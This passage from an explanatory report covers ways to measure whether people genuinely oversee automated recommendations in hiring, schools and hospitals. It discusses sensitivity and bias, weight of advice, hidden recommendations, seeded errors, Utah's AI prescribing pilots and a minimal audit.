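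Suppose the employer starts requiring a form for every override. Team A recognises mistakes as well as before, so its sensitivity is unchanged, but it overrides only when it is surer. Its false-override rate falls to 0.5 per cent, its catch rate falls to 38 per cent and its bias rises to 1.44. Making overrides more laborious should raise bias without changing sensitivity, whereas training that teaches people to recognise mistakes should raise sensitivity. An employer who measures sensitivity and bias before and after a rule change can tell whether the rule discouraged people from overriding or they simply had less to object to.

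The formulas assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and they give no usable result when a catch rate is 0 or 100 per cent. They also don't distinguish poor judgement from failure to read the files. A recruiter who reads half the files very well and ignores the rest can have the same sensitivity as one who reads all of them badly. To tell them apart, the employer needs to know what each one did with the files.

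### Signs that someone considered the case

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect. Ghanem proposes comparing the median review time with the time available and monitoring the length of the queue. But the median can hide cursory reviews. A recruiter who reads 60 per cent of her files properly and clicks through the others in five seconds each still has a normal median. It is more useful to count the decisions made faster than anyone could have read the file.

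Even that count needs interpreting, because a very short time can show that nobody read a file, but some files need only a glance. Long times can't show that anybody thought about a file, since the software records the same time whether a recruiter is thinking or at lunch with the file open. Overrides also take longer if they require a form.

When the system ranks cases, an employer can count how many files people open at each level of the ranking. This would have caught the manager in the ICO's traffic-light example, provided the software logged a glance differently from a proper reading. The count leaves out anyone a filter removed before the list appeared, and it doesn't show whether opening more files would have been worth the time. To find that out, the employer could take a few low-ranked applications at random, remove their scores and mix them with the ones the recruiter reads in full.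 If she invites some of them, the ranking is placing good candidates too low.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the system's answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer).

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 60 marks, the software suggests 80, and she settles on 75. She has moved 15 of the 20 marks towards the suggestion, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the suggestion, and 1 means she adopted it. For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer.

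The measure works only if the teacher records her mark before she sees the software's, and doing so may make her more independent than usual. It is undefined when the two marks are the same and erratic when they are close. For example, if her first mark is 79, the software's is 80 and her final mark is 83, the weight is 4. Averages can also mislead, because a teacher who splits the difference on every essay has an average weight of 0.5, and so does one who blindly adopts half the suggestions and ignores the other half.

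A high weight on the advice also doesn't show that the teacher was wrong to move toward it. An employer who knows the right answers should calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice. If a teacher gives both the same weight, she isn't telling them apart, even if she looks thoughtful.

### Hiding the recommendation in some cases

The heart-sound trial and other experiments show what people do with wrong advice. An employer can also run an experiment on ordinary work by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as researchers did with risk scores in the child protection trial. In those cases, the software still produces a recommendation but stores it where the reviewer can't see it.

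Suppose reviewers agree with the software in 92 per cent of cases when they see its recommendation and in 70 per cent when they don't. They would have reached the same answer on their own most of the time, and seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 22 percentage points. The 8 per cent override rate in the first group is not enough to show either of these things.

If the employer also learns the right answers, the comparison can show whether the influence helped. Here is one set of figures that fits the example, with 1,000 cases and 100 wrong recommendations in each group.

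| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right recommendations | 675 of 900 | 846 of 900 |
| Agreed with wrong recommendations | 25 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Wrong decisions | 250 | 128 |

When the reviewers saw the software's recommendation, they followed about three times as many of its mistakes. They also made about half as many mistakes overall, because the software was much more accurate than they were. A campaigner could quote the first fact and a vendor the second, but neither would mention that the software alone would have made only 100 mistakes.

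Hiding recommendations may make cases take longer, and colleagues may guess what the software would have recommended. The larger problem is that some recommendations help people. A hospital can't ethically switch off a reliable sepsis alarm for every tenth patient to study how nurses make decisions. If a few seconds' delay does no harm, it could instead hide the recommendation until clinicians have recorded their own judgement. This shows how often they change their minds, but not how they would have acted if they had never seen the recommendation.

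### Asking about authority and penalties

Usage records show few of the reasons why someone felt unable to depart from the system's recommendation. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can stay nominal when reviewers lack "time, evidence, or authority", and an employer can learn about all three by asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests what to ask. Under its design principles for oversight, reviewers should know they may override the system, overriding shouldn't harm their careers when the employer measures throughput, and their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

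Concrete questions work better than general ones, because staff who are asked "Do you feel free to disagree?" are inclined to say yes out of loyalty. An interviewer can instead ask a nurse when she last departed from an alarm's protocol, who had to approve it, how long approval took and what her manager did afterwards. The interviewer can then check the answers against appraisal forms, performance targets and disciplinary records. If the policy allows overrides but the appraisal form counts them as errors, the form is probably the better guide to how staff behave.

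Interviews can also reveal checking that leaves no trace in a log. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent produced anything, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. They also admitted to shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

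Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, because confidentiality agreements made people at other firms reluctant to talk. Reluctance is a bigger problem for an inquiry into penalties, since the staff with the most to fear are the least likely to volunteer. Anonymous surveys and an interviewer from outside the organisation help.

People also report their own attention unreliably. The analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the agent whose arguments they had adopted, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* thought they had checked enough when they had not. Interviews are therefore good evidence of whether people could depart from what the system prepared, but weak evidence of how well they considered doing so.

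### A framework for documenting oversight

Before measuring oversight, an organisation has to know who is supposed to oversee what. In a framework developed after a 2025 seminar, Gaube and colleagues separate the task, such as choosing applicants, from the oversight of that task, which has up to three layers. Real-time overseers can stop or change a single output. Systemic overseers watch for patterns across many cases and can have the software retrained or withdrawn. Compliance overseers enforce the law and contracts. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

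The framework also sets conditions for success. To monitor well, people must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is practical at that moment. Gaube and colleagues list effort, economic cost and reputational harm among the things that make an intervention less practical. This makes the framework more useful here than the ICO's draft criteria, which don't mention these three factors.

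Their hiring example concerns software that rates recorded job interviews. One part transcribes what the applicant says, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores the answers from 0 to 100 per cent fit. Poor sound causes transcription mistakes, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, which can lower the score.

A hiring manager oversees the system in real time. A warning tool alerts her to poor audio and a high rate of transcription errors, and she can ignore the score and judge the interview herself. A technician watches a dashboard for shifts in the ratings of different groups and can stop the software. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is unfair treatment and can also stop the software.

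Filling in the template showed that, with responsibility split between two designated overseers, each could assume that the other was dealing with a problem. The manager's job is another weakness, because she must complete the hiring quickly as well as check each applicant's score. The example lists the large number of applicants and the limited time for checking as reasons a bad score might go unnoticed. The warning tool is also limited, because nobody can know the true rate of transcription errors without a correct transcript for comparison.

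Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They filled it in themselves and did not test whether doing so reduces harmful decisions. A completed template records who should act. To find out whether the hiring manager actually does, her employer would have to sample interviews with poor sound and count how often she set the score aside.

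### Reviewing less as the record improves

Checking every case indefinitely is expensive, so some organisations start with full review and then reduce it. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves adults, offers only topical treatments such as creams, and does not cover severe acne. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments.

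| Stage | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | The rest, until 5 October 2027 | Reviews a sample every week |

The doctor's discretion shrinks with each stage. In stage 1 she can block a bad prescription, in stage 2 she can only correct it afterwards, and in stage 3 she never sees most prescriptions. Under the ICO's draft criteria, only stage 1 would count as human involvement in the decision. The reviews in stages 2 and 3 are quality control, which is a reasonable substitute when a mistake means that a patient uses the wrong cream for a few days, but would be a poor one for a drug that can do serious harm overnight.

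A clean record in stage 1 would be weak evidence that the system is safe. If one prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, the first 100 would still have a 37 per cent chance of containing no serious mistakes. If the doctors caught only 60 per cent of such mistakes, the chance of their finding none would rise to 55 per cent. Another 500 patients would give a much better test, but only if the doctors were still paying attention. The value of stage 3 depends on the size and randomness of the sample. If reviewers checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 10 per cent, they would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first week. If the rate rose only to 1 per cent, they would see one about every five weeks.

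The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement doesn't show that the recommendations were accurate, and the figure would be more informative if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the system's choice. Money could also affect how closely anyone checks the recommendations. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month, which would not pay for much of a doctor's time.

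It also matters who the reviewers work for. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians that oversees the pilot. Ghanem would want reviewers independent of those who build or operate the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, but lets it share data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

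An older Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, follows a similar plan. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which they sample about 10 per cent at random. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to object to the pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answered that physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first phase and that the state would analyse disagreements before allowing the second.

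The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the risk of each case in which a clinician disagreed with the system, and none was above "minor-to-moderate risk". Rating disagreements by risk is more informative than counting them, because one dangerous prescription renewal matters more than 20 minor disagreements about quantity.

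In another of the state's pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of 250 requests, and then on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, before review drops to monthly samples. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, so a physician who finds a fifth doubtful case knows that objecting could delay the whole project. If the company employs her, this gives her an incentive to agree with the system.

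### How people game the measures

The opposite target, a minimum number of overrides, is no better. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a bank tells its reviewers to override at least 5 per cent to prove that they are independent. Reviewers who can't tell which recommendations are wrong will override 50 at random. They will correct about five mistakes and create about 45, so the number of wrong decisions will rise from 100 to about 140. More cunning reviewers will meet the quota with trivial changes, such as moving a loan's start date by a day.

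The other measures are just as easy to satisfy without reviewing applications carefully. If the employer sets a minimum reading time, people will leave files open. If it counts low-ranked applications opened, they will click through the bottom of the list. Reviewers who must record a judgement before they see the recommendation can write down what they expect the software to propose. Managers can cheat too, for instance by planting only obvious errors.

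An employer can limit gaming by not tying the measures to pay or promotion, and using them instead to find faults in the system and the working conditions. It can also combine measures that are hard to fake at the same time. For example, a recruiter can keep a file open for four minutes without reading it, but she can't then explain to a colleague why she rejected the applicant. The most reliable defence is to have someone else decide a random sample of cases again, because a reviewer can do well on this check only by making good decisions.

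### Planting errors among real cases

Seeded errors avoid the long wait for outcomes because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Airport security uses a version of this method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and tells the screener straight away when the weapon was not real.

A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. The method suits human reviewers as well as programs. If a reviewer misses 60 per cent of the real errors and 20 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the test greatly overstates how well she catches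 real errors. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when people see the system's answer before they form their own, though he has not tested this.

Seeding errors also makes people look harder if they know about it. Ghanem counts that as an advantage, because a reviewer who occasionally finds a mistake stays alert. But the catch rate during seeding will overstate how alert people are after it stops.

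In live work, the most serious risk is that a planted error takes effect. A hospital that attached a false "no interaction" message to a real patient's prescription would be relying on a doctor whose attention it doubted to catch the error. It should use a simulator, or old cases with the names removed. An employer can add an invented application to a real pile, as long as the software withdraws it before anyone sends invitations and it never takes one of the twelve interview places. It still takes up four minutes that a real applicant might have had. An invented pupil wouldn't work in a school, because teachers know their classes.

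Staff should know that errors are planted to test them, but not when, and should learn the result soon afterwards. Secret tests that end in discipline would add to the fear of blame that makes people follow the system. Someone outside the team should approve the planted errors beforehand and confirm afterwards that all of them have been removed.

### A minimal audit

A small organisation can't run all these tests, but it can find serious failures with a few days' work. The examples in the table are a school where software proposes each pupil's maths level, the recruiter with 400 applications, and a hospital with drug alerts.

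| | School | Employer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people depart? | Ask teachers anonymously who must approve a change of level and what happened last time | Compare the recruitment policy with recruiters' targets and appraisals | Ask staff on every shift, including nights, how they would get an exception |
| Did they consider it? | Have teachers record a level for 40 random pupils before they see the proposal | Count the files opened in each band of scores | Compare overrides and response times for each type of alert |
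| Did departing help? | Where teacher and software disagree, give the pupil a short set of problems from both levels | Have a second recruiter read 50 unopened applications without their scores | Have pharmacists check 100 overrides and 100 orders that doctors changed after an alert |

In the school, the person who marks the problems should not know which level the teacher chose. Forty pupils may produce only about a dozen disagreements between teachers and the software. That is too few to show whether teachers are better judges than the software, but enough to show whether they ever keep their own view. Whatever the result, the problems will help to place those pupils.

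The employer should mix ten applications from people it invited with the 50 unopened ones, to check that the second recruiter can recognise a good candidate. At four minutes each, the 60 files take four hours. If she would have invited several of the 50, the ranking is causing the firm to miss good applicants. If she would have invited none, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 320 unopened files could still contain about 17 people worth inviting.

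The hospital needs to check the changed orders because a doctor who obeys a mistaken alert leaves a patient without a drug, as happened to four patients in the Philadelphia trial. Pharmacists should also check some orders that set off no alert. If the software misses a dangerous combination, the doctor has no alert to override, and every measure based on overrides will count the case as a success or leave it out.

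All three should begin by asking whether people could depart from the system's recommendation. This is the easiest question to answer, and it affects how to interpret everything else. If nurses on the night shift can't reach a doctor to approve an exception, a low catch rate is no evidence that they failed to notice the mistakes, and training them about automation bias would not help.
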